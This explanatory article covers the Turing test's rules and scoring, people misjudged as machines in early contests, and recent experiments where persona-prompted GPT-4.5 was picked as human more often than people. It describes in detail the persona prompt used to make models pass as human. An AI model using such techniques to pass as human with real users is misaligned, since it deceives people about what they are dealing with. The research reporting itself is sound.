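# People judged less human than chatbots, and what this shows about Turing-style tests

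## How the imitation game works and how a person can lose it

The imitation game, usually called the Turing test, is a text conversation after which a judge must say who is human and who is a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too meaningless to discuss. For decades people mostly asked whether any program could pass. In the mid-2020s researchers began to report games in which people lost to chatbots, meaning that judges who chatted with both picked the chatbot as the human more often than they picked the person. The rules partly explain this, because only some versions of the game make a person's score depend entirely on the machine's.

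### Turing's rules

Turing started from a parlour game for three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from a judge (C), who may be of either sex. The judge knows the two players only as X and Y, questions them, and then decides which is the man and which is the woman. The answers are typewritten, ideally sent by teleprinter, so the judge can't identify the players by their voices. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly. If he is X and the judge asks how long X's hair is, he might say it is shingled, with strands nine inches long.

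The woman's job is to help the judge, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. She can add "I am the woman, don't listen to him!", but Turing saw that this would not help her, because the man can type the same thing. A human witness facing a machine has the same problem, because the machine can send any sentence the human might offer as proof of being human.

Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, reads the man–woman game as part of the scoring, because it sets the error rate that the machine has to match. If judges mistook the man for the woman in three games out of ten, the machine would need to cause three errors in ten. Turing gave no figure for the man. Later in the paper he has a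 man take the woman's part, and the version now in use ignores sex and has a judge, a machine and a person.

The two numbers that people usually attach to the test come from a different passage, in which Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this is a prediction about machines around the year 2000, separate from the test's criterion. The prediction is also modest, because a machine that only just fulfilled it would be taken for the human in 30% of games and lose the other 70%. Two years later Turing sounded more cautious. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has studied the scripts of his radio talks, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the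 Imitation Game* that he then expected it to take "at least 100 years" before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred.

The five minutes have survived as a customary time limit, though experimenters have also used two, ten and fifteen.

Turing worried that the game might be unfair to the machine. A man who tried to pass for a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, so perhaps the odds were weighted too heavily against a machine that had to pass for a man. He answered that the objection would not matter if a machine did well anyway. He also let the machine deceive the judge, and on the radio he allowed it "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". In one of his sample exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness waits about thirty seconds before replying 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing's criterion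 and forecast both concern a machine that catches up with a human player, and they don't cover one that judges consider more human than the person.

### The players, and the two ways to misjudge them

The judge, whom many papers call the interrogator, asks the questions and gives the verdict. The judge is usually a person but can also be an AI system. *Human or Machine?* (2026), which moved the test from typed text to spoken dialogue, tried nine AI models as judges. They were right 45% of the time on average, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 63% of the time. The figure for human judges was 73%.

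"Witness" is Turing's term for the hidden person or machine that the judge questions. When the machine is a large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, experimenters often give it a persona prompt, which tells it what human character to play and how to write. The prompt might describe a bored student who sends short messages without capital letters and doesn't know many of the things the judge mentions. The human witness gets no character to play, and in Turing's version is told only to help the judge.

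Judges can mistake a machine for a human or a human for a machine. The second error is called the confederate effect, because organisers of some contests called the human witnesses confederates. At the 2003 Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing-test competition, two judges rated one woman "definitely a machine".

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a simple program with human qualities. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1966 program ELIZA picked keywords out of a user's sentence and repeated them back in the manner of a psychotherapist, and some users believed they were writing to a real person. The term fits less well when a judge mistakes a modern language model for a person, because the model is far from simple and people disagree about how far it deserves to be credited with human qualities.

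### One witness or two

In a three-party test, the judge talks to one human and one machine at the same time and must choose which is the human. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a current example in which the judge sees the two conversations side by side on a split screen and knows that one witness is a person and the other an AI.

In a two-party test, the judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human or machine. Turing noted in 1950 that this form of the game, "with the player B omitted", was already in common use as the viva voce, an oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has learnt it parrot fashion. He returned to it in a BBC radio discussion, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), where a jury replaces the single judge and gives its verdict "quite a number of times".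 On some of those occasions the hidden party really is a man. Without this condition, a juror could say "machine" every time and never be wrong.

The two formats produce scores that look alike but mean different things. A three-party test yields a win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Since the judge must pick one witness, a person loses every game the machine wins, and the human's score is always 100% minus the machine's. In a two-party test, the rate at which the machine is judged human does not determine the rate for people.

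Ten imaginary games of each kind show the difference. In the three-party games, ten judges each face one person and one machine, and seven of them pick the machine as the human. The machine's win rate is 70%, so the person's must be 30%. In the two-party games, five judges talk to a machine and five others talk to a person. Three of the five who met the machine call it human, but this doesn't determine how many of the other five call the person human. It could be all five, four, or one.

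| | Three-party test | Two-party test |
|---|---|---|
| Ten games | each judge meets a person and a machine | five judges meet a machine, five meet a person |
| Judge takes the machine for human | 7 of 10 (70%) | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Judge takes the person for human | 3 of 10 (30%) | 4 of 5 (80%) |
| Sum of the two rates | always 100% | anything from 0% to 200% |

In a UC San Diego study, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games, so they picked the person it played against in the other 27%. The second figure follows from the first, so it isn't extra evidence that people have become worse at seeming human.

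The point of comparison also changes, because a win rate has a natural benchmark of 50%, the result if judges guess, while a two-party score has none. Readers therefore need to know how people scored under the same conditions. Wellyanto and colleagues cite an example from earlier work by Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen, the cognitive scientists behind the San Diego experiments. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, well short of the 66% for human witnesses. Without the human score, the model's result could suggest that judges were unable to tell it from a person.

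That 66% also shows that the confederate effect can occur without a rival machine in the conversation. Each judge had only one witness to consider, yet judges took about a third of the people for machines. Similarly, human judges in the speech study were right about roughly 70% of the dialogues between two people and 84% of those between a person and a machine, so they misjudged the purely human conversations nearly twice as often.

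One weakness of two-party scores is that they depend on how readily a judge says "human". A judge who always says it gives people and machines alike a perfect score. In *Human or Machine?*, several AI judges labelled most of the dialogues as human, while another leaned heavily towards "machine". A three-party test avoids this problem because the judge must label one participant "human" and the other "machine".

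A drawback of the three-party game is that it only compares the two witnesses. A person whom every judge would accept in a two-party test may still lose game after game to a machine that seems slightly more human, and a judge who suspects that both witnesses are machines must still name one of them as the person. A judge who takes the machine for the human also takes the human for a machine, so the two errors cannot be separated. The verdict does not show whether something in the machine's messages attracted the judge or something in the person's messages put the judge off.

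Wellyanto and colleagues devised a variant of the game that shows most clearly how a person can lose a three-party test without failing to act human. Their judges had to identify a particular person, an author of the paper, rather than just any human. The machine drew on ten years of the author's private messages, and the judges were the author's friends and colleagues. They picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds and the program in the other seven. With so few rounds, that split does not differ reliably from chance. The same caution applies to the seven wins in ten imagined above, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about one time in three. But chance does not explain a lopsided result that holds up over hundreds of games.

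### Whose doing is a loss?

When a person loses, the cause could be the machine, the person or the judge, and any of them could produce the same score. Suppose again that judges pick the machine in seven games of ten. The machine may converse so well that an attentive judge with sensible expectations would choose it over most people. Or the people may have played badly. Turing's human player is supposed to help the judge, but a volunteer who answers "not much" to every question for five minutes gives the judge almost no evidence. When Wellyanto and colleagues ran their game with human players only, they tried to prevent this by paying the judge and the genuine witness five dollars each for a correct verdict, and the impersonator ten for a wrong one. The judges may also have looked for the wrong things, even though both witnesses played as expected. A judge who believes that only machines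 write in full sentences will vote against a person who writes carefully.

The win rate is the same in all three cases, so researchers disagree about what it measures. They hold four views, and more than one can be true of the same game. The view closest to Turing's own is that a machine that passes has shown a capability, because nothing could keep up a human conversation under free questioning without much of the competence that people bring to it. A second view is that judges reward style, a casual manner that the model has learnt from human writing and that the persona prompt brings out. A third is that a win measures skill at deception, because the machine's task is to make someone believe a falsehood. The fourth attributes the result to judges' mistaken beliefs about how people and machines write, which lead them to reject real people who do not match those beliefs.

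## People mistaken for machines in the early contests

Judges mistook people for machines long before any program could hold much of a conversation. Most of the programs in the contests of 1991 to 2014 matched keywords, echoed the judge's own words or changed the subject, so the programs' skill is a poor explanation for these mistakes. The contests are therefore useful for studying how the person and the judge contributed to them.

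### The Shakespeare expert of 1991

The first Loebner Prize contest was held at Boston's Computer Museum on 8 November 1991. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, who refereed in the room where the hidden humans sat, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994). The organisers knew that no program would survive Turing's open questioning, so they gave each witness, whether program or person, a single topic and forbade the judges to use "trickery or guile". The ten judges were members of the public, recruited through a newspaper advertisement and chosen for having no special knowledge of computers. Each talked to six programs and two people. The organisers had planned for four people, but some of the rented computers failed, and the conversations shrank from about fifteen minutes to about seven. Each judge then ranked the eight witnesses from least to most human and drew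 a line between the supposed computers and the supposed humans.

The programs were poor. The winning program, whose topic was "whimsical conversation", often repeated the judges' sentences with the pronouns swapped, sometimes wrongly. Five of the ten judges still judged it human. Shieber thought the choice of topic explained this, since a judge can read almost any non sequitur as whimsy.

Cynthia Clay, a writer who talked about Shakespeare, had the opposite trouble. By Shieber's count three judges classed her as a computer, and at least one of them reasoned that no "human would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". Peter Seibel, who interviewed Clay for *Turing Test, Etc* (1992), and the contest's organiser, the psychologist Robert Epstein, both put the number at two. Nearly every judge asked for her favourite play, and she named a different one each time to keep herself interested.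 She also answered a question that the six programs probably could not have. When someone asked why people called Mario Cuomo, then governor of New York, "Hamlet on the Hudson", she replied "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

The judge who found Clay too learned was wrong about both what people can know and what computers could do in 1991. The interviews to select judges may have encouraged the second mistake. Applicants chatted with ELIZA, a program that imitates a psychotherapist, on a laptop with no wires attached, and Seibel reports that over half of them thought they were talking to a human. Some of the judges later told Shieber and his colleagues that this experience had raised their expectations of the programs. Judge Rose-Ann San Martino, whose first conversation was with Clay, couldn't decide whether Clay was a person or a program because she didn't yet know how well a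 computer might talk.

The scoring may have added to the errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two of the witnesses were human, but two judges classed only one witness as human. Since there were two people, each of those judges must have classed at least one of them as a computer. The ten judges got three of their twenty verdicts on people wrong (15%, or 10% on Epstein's count) and eight of their sixty verdicts on programs wrong (13%). On either count, they misjudged people about as often as they misjudged the programs, which could barely follow a sentence.

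### How the error got its name

The 2003 contest, at the University of Surrey, used two-party tests. Two judges gave one of the hidden humans, a woman, a score of 1.00, meaning "definitely a machine". Two judges also gave that score to the other hidden human, a man. One judge gave it to both, so the four scores came from three judges.

Two years later, Huma Shah and Odette Henry named this error in *The Confederate Effect in Human-Machine Textual Interaction*. They showed transcripts from the Surrey contest to 99 readers, some aged 8 to 12 and the rest adults up to 35. The readers recognised the prize-winning program, Jabberwock, as a machine in its conversation with one judge. But some also mistook the hidden humans for machines, and some even mistook the judges. Judges mostly ask questions and aren't trying to prove anything about themselves, so this result suggests that a few minutes of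 ordinary typing can look mechanical to someone looking for a machine.

### Games with no machine in them

Shah then designed the 2008 contest at the University of Reading and organised it with Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics. According to *The Turing test is more than mere theatre* (Cambridge University Press, 2016), it was the first to hide pairs of humans and pairs of machines among the usual mixed pairs. Shah and Warwick report in *Distinguishing AI from Male/Female Dialogue* that the contest had 96 five-minute games on a split screen, 24 of them with two human witnesses. No one explicitly told the judges that some pairs were two humans or two machines.

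In one of these games, a male judge asked both witnesses whether they liked science fiction. One, an international student, said yes and asked the judge the same thing. When the judge asked for his favourite film, he only asked the question back. When the judge mentioned that morning's rain, the student replied "it was fun getting wet" and again returned the question. The judge called him a machine, saying the student had "missed some questions". Shah and Warwick suggest that cultural differences may have played a part, since the student asked questions where the judge expected answers.

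That explanation has a weakness, because the other witness was just as evasive. She answered "it depends" when asked about science fiction and again when asked whether she was there in a "human or non human capacity", and she hadn't noticed the rain. The judge accepted her as human, though he thought she was a man. Perhaps he assumed that one of the two had to be a machine and chose the more likely one. When both witnesses are people, a clever program can't be the cause of the error, but a judge who expects one machine per pair will still look for one.

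Another game shows that such a conversation may be weak evidence of whether someone is human. A teenage girl discussed badgers and squirrels with a judge, who correctly decided she was human but thought she was a British man in his twenties. Years later, a professor who read the same transcript wrote that he thought she was "not human".

Judges with experience in the subject made these mistakes too. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his students took part in nine of the 2008 games and published an evaluation of the contest. Shah and Warwick (2010) replied in *Hidden interlocutor misidentification in practical Turing Tests* that the group had mistaken a machine for a human and a human for a machine without noticing, and had been right less than 56% of the time. Shah and Warwick were defending a contest they had organised, and nine games is a small sample, but they knew which interlocutors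 were human.

### Three conversations at Bletchley Park

On 23 June 2012, the hundredth anniversary of Turing's birth, Warwick and Shah ran 180 tests at Bletchley Park with 30 judges, 25 hidden humans and five programs. Some judges questioned one witness at a time, and others questioned two at once. In *Human misidentification in Turing tests*, Warwick and Shah later examined conversations from that day in which judges mistook people for machines. They published several of the transcripts, with their comments, in *Intelligent Agents* and *The Future of Human-Machine Communications*.

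In one conversation, the judge asked for the witness's name and got the reply "I do not have a name." The witness also said they didn't recall going to school or working, had no plans for the weekend, and had never been to Bletchley Park, where the conversation was taking place. The judge decided that the witness was a machine, and Warwick and Shah find this decision defensible. They think the witness may have understood the last question to be about earlier visits, and went too far in protecting personal details. The organisers had asked the hidden humans not to reveal who they were, which probably contributed to the answer about having no name.

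Warwick himself was the witness in another game. The judge wrote "I'm good", and Warwick, pretending to take this for a name, asked whether it was "like in the Good Life", a British television comedy about a couple called Tom and Barbara Good. The judge didn't know the programme and asked what he meant. Warwick explained that they had left the rat race, and the judge asked whether those were his names. The judge decided that Warwick was definitely a machine. Warwick and Shah suggest that the failed joke caused this verdict, but none of the six judges who questioned Warwick that day classified him as human, so his other answers may have hurt him too. Asked what he was looking forward to, he wrote "Life in general I guess, different emotions and feelings that it brings", which is vague enough to make a judge suspicious.

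A third judge opened with the word "pastasciutta", Italian for pasta with sauce, and asked whether the witness saw anything familiar in it. The witness replied "I cannot see any sexual aspect at all", apparently taking "familiar" in its old sense of sexually intimate. When pressed to try again, the witness was "bored with it". This judge, too, was certain that the witness was a machine. Warwick and Shah point to missing knowledge on both sides, since the witness didn't recognise the Italian word and the judge didn't recognise the sexual meaning of "familiar". They also doubt that the question was useful, because whether a witness knows the word wouldn't show that the witness is human.

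### Why the suggested reasons explain so little

The reasons judges mistook people for machines fall into a few groups. For each reason, though, a witness in the same contests did much the same thing and a judge accepted them as human.

| Behaviour | A person whom a judge took for a machine | A witness whom a judge took for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Great knowledge | Clay, on Shakespeare | Clay again, according to most of her judges |
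| Short or dull answers | the witness with no name | a student who replied "nopes" and "no idea" |
| Evasion | the student at Reading who returned questions | Eugene Goostman, a program that kept changing the subject |
| Humour | Warwick, on *The Good Life* | a man or woman who claimed to be the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo |
| No shared background | the witness puzzled by "pastasciutta" | a program that named a pop group the judge had never heard of |
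| Leading the conversation | a man who steered a teenage judge from one band to the next | a program that offered to tell a joke and then asked questions of its own |

Warwick and Shah praise the programs in the right-hand column for taking control of the conversation, but suggest that the man in the last row may have failed because he dominated his. Both comments may be true, but they were made after the verdicts and couldn't have been used to predict them. The judge who heard the joke was certain that the program telling it was human, although it had said that it could see only "RGB values", the numbers a computer uses for colours.

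Judges' own reasons would be better evidence, but few are on record. Dan Falk, who judged at Bletchley Park and wrote *What It's Like to Judge the Turing Test*, explained why he judged one witness human. He had suggested that the later *Star Wars* films were bad, and the witness replied "Absolutely! Lucas should be shot!" Falk concluded that only a human film fan could be so angry. But a programmer could have stored that sentence in advance, so Falk's rule was no more reliable than the one that got Clay mistaken for a machine.

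### How far to trust the contests

Shieber judged that the 1991 event was neither designed nor run as a controlled experiment. The later tests were better organised, but the published conversations are still a selection. *Some Implications of a Sample of Practical Turing Tests* (Warwick, Shah and Moor, 2013) presents six of more than 150 games, chosen because their results were unexpected. Such cases can prove that an error happens but not how often. Warwick also organised the tests, served as a witness and helped to write the explanation of his own failure, so that explanation is not independent.

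The hidden humans had little reason to try hard. Warwick and Shah told them to be themselves and gave them no payment or other incentive. In *What Role Does the Hidden Human Play in the Turing Test?*, the computer scientist Robin Hill found no discussion of what this person is supposed to do, including whether they may refuse to answer, sulk or take a nap, and whether they can win or lose.

The writer Brian Christian was a hidden human at the 2009 Loebner Prize while researching a book, as he recalls in Smithsonian's *Man or Computer?* He thought the usual advice to "just be yourself" was naive, and he prepared in earnest. He won the prize for the person the judges found most convincing, which gave his book its title, *The Most Human Human*. One success can't show that the preparation made the difference, but it raises the possibility that many of the misjudged people would have done better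 if they had been given a reason to try.

Warwick told Live Science, for its article *Flaw Detected in Turing Test*, that judges mistook people for machines "very often", because "some humans say silly things". He had also noticed that when a program broke down and stayed silent, the judge could never say that it was a machine, so a silent witness was in some ways safer than one who talked. The tests that he and Shah ran at the Royal Society in London in 2014 give a rough figure for the error. Each judge knew that they faced one person and one program, but *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities* (Warwick and Shah, 2016) explains that the score sheet had a separate entry for each witness, with "unsure" as a third option, so a judge could recognise the program and still fail to recognise the person. Eugene Goostman, a program that posed as a thirteen-year-old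 Ukrainian boy, escaped detection in 33% of its thirty games. The figure rises to 45% if one adds the three or four games in which the judge identified the program but didn't classify the person as human.

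## Experiments in which chatbots were judged human more often than people

Starting in 2023, researchers ran the imitation game with far more players than any contest had, using software to randomly pair players with a person or a language model. This let them measure how often judges mistook real people for machines, which the contests had shown only roughly. At first, people were still judged human more often than the language models were.

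### The two-party tests of 2023 and 2024

The largest experiment was a free online game called "Human or Not?", which Daniel Jannai and colleagues released in 2023. Players chatted with a stranger for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a person or a bot. Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) report in *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* that over 1.5 million people played in the first month. Players guessed correctly 68% of the time overall and 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. They therefore judged people to be human more than 68% of the time, compared with about 40% for bots.

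The game gives little evidence of how people come across when they try to seem human. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, point out that the game had no separate judges and witnesses, and that some players amused themselves by answering as an AI would. A person judged to be a bot may therefore have been trying to seem like one.

The same year, Cameron Jones and Ben Bergen tested GPT-4 in two-party games on a public website. At best, it passed 49.7% of the time, compared with 66% for people. Their paper, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, also gives pass rates for two weaker machines, 22% for ELIZA and 20% for GPT-3.5. Players who knew more about language models, or had played more games, were better at spotting the machines. But the players chose to visit the site and could return as often as they liked, so they may differ from people in general.

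Jones and Bergen (2024) ran a more controlled version in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and each person played one five-minute game. One group served as human witnesses. The other four groups were judges, who questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA and the human witnesses respectively. Jones and Bergen had developed the public game's best persona prompt by studying that game's transcripts and verdicts, and they used a lightly revised version here.

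Judges took GPT-4 for human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and people in 67%. People's lead over GPT-4 was unlikely to be due to chance, but as in the public game, judges took about a third of the people for machines. Jones and Bergen think this is because judges have come to expect more of AI. Judges can conclude that a sensible reply came from a person only if programs are too bad to produce one.

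Two of their published examples show how unreliable a single verdict can be. One judge was completely certain that GPT-4 was human, explaining that it had taken a while to google Addis Ababa. Another was completely certain that a person was an AI, partly because of the "long time for responses". The experimenters had delayed GPT-4's messages to stop it from replying at superhuman speed.

Machines were first judged human more often than people in an experiment whose judges could not ask questions. In 2024, researchers gave transcripts of Turing tests to people who had not taken part in them, and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and asked them to decide whether each witness was a human or an AI. The human readers and both models were less accurate than judges who had held the conversations, and overall they were wrong more often than right. All three also judged the best GPT-4 witness human more often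 than they judged people human. The experiment did not show whether judges who could question a person and a machine side by side would make the same mistake.

### GPT-4.5 against 284 people

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had judges compare chatbots with people directly. They released a first version in March 2025, and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in May 2026 with an additional, longer experiment. They had reason to expect chatbots to do well. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had already passed as human in 77% of two-party games, compared with 67% for people in the 2024 experiment, though no judge had compared the two directly.

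The participants were 126 psychology students at UC San Diego (average age 21), who received course credit, and 158 people from Prolific (average age 39), who were paid a fixed amount. Everyone played eight rounds, four as judge and four as witness, in random order. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen, sent the first message in each, and could send one message of up to 300 characters at a time. After five minutes, or earlier if they wished, the judge chose one witness as the human, rated their confidence and gave a reason. The human witnesses were instructed simply to convince the judge that they were human.

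Each judge met four machines, one from each of four groups. One group contained only GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt, and another contained only Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B with the same prompt. No judge therefore met GPT-4.5 with its persona more than once, so a few gullible judges could not have produced its score by being fooled repeatedly. The experiment included ELIZA to check that judges were paying attention. If they had been guessing, they would have judged it human in about half of its games. Jones and Bergen preregistered the experiment, writing down their hypotheses before collecting the data.

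The persona prompt had done best in a trial of five prompts and seven language models. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026), which Jones co-wrote, prints it in full. The prompt describes a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. The model should keep most replies shorter than five words, leave out full stops and apostrophes, use slang such as "fr" (for real) and "ngl" (not gonna lie) now and then, and not pretend to know much about the world. The prompt also includes recent news, popular songs, the rules of the game, what the judge sees on the screen and, in the Prolific version, the participants' pay.

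Hager and colleagues also publish a pair of conversations from the experiment, in which the judge asks both witnesses what they like to do in their free time. One says they like hiking and the beach and, when asked for details, names the Torrey Pines and Iron Mountain trails and the beach at Windansea. This witness usually orders a cheeseburger without tomato and "animal style" fries at In-N-Out. The other witness says they play *League* and *Overwatch*. When the judge mentions a group of YouTubers, this witness replies that they haven't heard of them "ngl" but might check them out. They also say they are "San Diego born and raised" and recommend a taco restaurant in Chula Vista.

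One of the two is a machine, but Hager and colleagues don't say which, because they use the pair to test AI judges. The gamer sounds more like the character in the persona prompt, but writes "haven't" and "what's" with apostrophes, which the prompt forbids. The hiker ends a sentence with a full stop, which the prompt also forbids. Models don't follow such instructions perfectly, so neither slip shows which one is the machine. The local names don't show it either, because language models are also trained on text about San Diego's beaches and tacos.

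The experiment included 1,023 games across all the machines. Judges picked GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt as the human in 185 of its 254 games, or 73%. Judges who were guessing would almost never produce such an uneven split. LLaMa with the same prompt won 56% of its games. Without the persona, both models lost most of their games. The table gives the results for each group and for the longer experiment that followed.

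| Machine | Judges | Time limit | Games | Judge picks the machine as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | students | 5 minutes | 107 | 69% |
| GPT-4.5 with persona | Prolific | 5 minutes | 147 | 76% |
| LLaMa with persona | students | 5 minutes | 108 | 45% |
| LLaMa with persona | Prolific | 5 minutes | 139 | 65% |
| LLaMa with persona | Prolific | 15 minutes | 151 | 56% |
| GPT-5 with persona | Prolific | 15 minutes | 150 | 59% |
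| ELIZA | students | 5 minutes | 60 | 18% |
| ELIZA | Prolific | 5 minutes | 73 | 27% |
| ELIZA | Prolific | 15 minutes | 95 | 17% |

GPT-4.5 was judged human more often than people were, both by the students and on Prolific, and by far more than chance would explain. LLaMa was judged human more often than people only on Prolific, and its 45% among the students is close enough to half to count as a tie. The most secure finding is therefore limited to GPT-4.5 with one prompt.

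LLaMa's win rate also depended on the participants, differing by about twenty points between the two groups, although the model was the same and the prompts differed only in background details such as course schedules and pay. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had more in common with each other and could check whether a witness knew the latest slang or the lunch spots on campus. Age may be another reason. The student witnesses were about as old as the character the machine played, whereas on Prolific the machine posed as a teenager among people who were mostly much older. The students still picked GPT-4.5 over their fellow students more than two times in three.

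Hager and colleagues later gave 557 pairs of these conversations to newer AI judges. In the games with a persona prompt, where the human judges had been right about 40% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was right 59% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 58%, a little better than guessing. Across all the pairs, including those with ELIZA and the models without a persona, GPT-3.5 scored only 40% and GPT-4 48%, so the AI readers in the 2024 transcript study did poorly partly because of which models were used. Hager and colleagues caution that the newer models may have seen text by GPT-4.5 and LLaMa in training, which would make the task easier for them.

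### Three times as long

The first experiment limited games to five minutes, and half of them contained eight messages or fewer per conversation. For the paper's final version, Jones and Bergen therefore ran a second preregistered experiment with 205 people from Prolific and a limit of 15 minutes. Judges could not stop early, and the median conversation had 22 messages. GPT-4.5 was no longer available from OpenAI, so Jones and Bergen used GPT-5 with the same persona prompt.

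Across 396 games, judges chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of its games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Judges still could not pick out the person when the machine had a persona. But LLaMa only tied with people, and the evidence that GPT-5 did better than them is weak. Judges chose it in 89 of 150 games, which only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons.

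Comparing GPT-4.5's 76% on Prolific with GPT-5's 59% does not isolate the effect of the extra time, because the model changed along with the time limit. LLaMa and ELIZA allow a fairer comparison because they were in both Prolific experiments. LLaMa's win rate fell from 65% to 56%, and ELIZA's fell from 27% to 17%. Either fall could easily be chance, but together they suggest that longer conversations help judges somewhat, though not enough to make them better than guessing against LLaMa. Within the 15-minute games, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate.

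GPT-5, from 2025, is the newest model tested against people in these three-party experiments. Hager and colleagues' study used 2026 models only as judges, so its results don't show how often those models would pass as human. Judges also fail to recognise machines in languages other than English, as Finnish judges in *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) did no better than chance.

### Experiments in which judges found the person

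Temtsin, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) got the opposite result in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*. In their three-party test, judges identified GPT-4-Turbo as the machine in 36 of 37 games. The researchers set out to follow Turing's instructions more closely than earlier experimenters had. Participants came in person, and the conversations had no time limit. The researchers also had people play Turing's man–woman game as a benchmark for the machine. They criticise Jones and Bergen's experiment for departing from Turing's design.

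Rahimov and colleagues describe a smaller test with a similar result. Ricardo Restrepo Echavarría ran ten games over WhatsApp, each lasting about seven minutes, and judges recognised ChatGPT-4 in nine of them. Ten games are too few to estimate a rate, but the result makes it unlikely that the judges were guessing.

Rahimov and colleagues tested how much the conditions matter by using the same model in two versions of the test. In the simple version, a judge chatted with one witness for two minutes. In the enhanced version, the judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, and the judge and the human witness each earned a bonus that doubled their 50-cent pay if the judge chose correctly. The human witness was supposed to help the judge as well as seem human. Everyone had a single role, read instructions for that role only, and had to pass a short quiz on them.

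When the chatbot had no persona, the judges were right in 28 of 41 simple games and 27 of 29 enhanced ones. When it was prompted to use typos, sarcasm and personal anecdotes, they were right in 18 of 41 simple games and 22 of 31 enhanced ones. Rahimov and colleagues conclude that the enhanced test detects a machine that passes the simple one.

The experiment supports this less well than it appears to. In the simple version the hidden partner was always an AI, so a tendency to answer "AI" raised judges' scores, but it didn't help them in the enhanced version. The two percentages therefore measure different things. The enhanced version also changed the time, the pay, the instructions and the number of witnesses at once, so the result cannot show which change helped. The machine was Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model with about one four-hundredth as many parameters (the numbers a model learns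 in training) as the LLaMa that tied with people in San Diego.

### What could explain the conflict

The experiments differ in nearly every respect that might matter.

| | Jones and Bergen | Temtsin and colleagues | Rahimov and colleagues, enhanced test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | GPT-4.5, GPT-5, LLaMa-3.1-405B | GPT-4-Turbo | Llama 3.2 1B |
| Time | 5 or 15 minutes | no limit | 5 minutes |
| Setting | online | in person | online |
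| Bonus for a correct verdict | none | none | for both humans |
| Judge picks the person | 27% against GPT-4.5, 41% against GPT-5, 44% against LLaMa | 97% | 71% with a persona prompt, 93% without |

The simplest explanation for judges' success in some tests is that the models were worse. GPT-4-Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, and Jones and Bergen describe the tests in which judges succeeded as tests of older models. Their results partly support this explanation, since GPT-4o without a persona won only 21% of its games.

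But this cannot be the whole explanation, because ELIZA, a program from 1966, won 23% of San Diego's five-minute games. GPT-4-Turbo won one of its 37 games against Temtsin and colleagues' participants. At ELIZA's rate it would have won eight or nine, and even at the 17% ELIZA scored in the longer experiment it would have won about six. GPT-4-Turbo is a far better conversationalist than ELIZA, so the people who faced it were probably either better judges or better witnesses than those in San Diego.

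Rahimov and colleagues also take ELIZA's wins as a sign that something was wrong with the San Diego experiment. They blame the lack of a bonus and having each person play both roles, which could confuse players or lead them to expect the next machine to resemble the last one. These worries are reasonable, and a player who earns the same whatever the verdict has little reason to try hard. But some of ELIZA's wins came from judges who thought an AI wouldn't be so rude. Those judges were paying attention, and a bonus might make them more careful without changing what they believe about AI.

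The prompt matters at least as much as the model. In an experiment that assigned prompts at random, GPT-4.5 won most of its games with the persona and lost most of them without it. Rahimov and colleagues' tiny model also did better with a character to play, winning nine of 31 enhanced games, compared with two of 29 without one. Jones and Bergen chose their persona after several rounds of testing with real judges, and published it only after Temtsin and colleagues had released their first results. An experimenter who sees a model fail with one prompt learns more about that prompt than about what the model could do with a better one.

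The time limit looks less important, since tripling it in San Diego changed the results only a little. But Jones and Bergen's longer experiment tested only 15-minute games, which judges had to fill even if they had made up their minds after three minutes. In a game with no limit, judges can continue until they feel sure, so they will spend longest on the difficult cases.

Meeting in person may also have helped, because people who have travelled to a laboratory and have a researcher nearby are less likely to be distracted while answering messages. The San Diego students did much better against LLaMa than the Prolific group, which is some evidence that the choice of participants changes the outcome. However, both groups played online, so their results cannot show the effect of a laboratory.

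The numbers of games are also very unequal, but both results can be correct. Temtsin and colleagues' 37 games and Jones and Bergen's 254 with GPT-4.5 are enough to show that GPT-4-Turbo failed under the first set of conditions and GPT-4.5 succeeded under the second. Finding out which difference between the experiments explains the results would require giving GPT-4.5's persona to a comparable model and testing it against well-motivated people with no time limit, or testing GPT-4-Turbo in the San Diego games.

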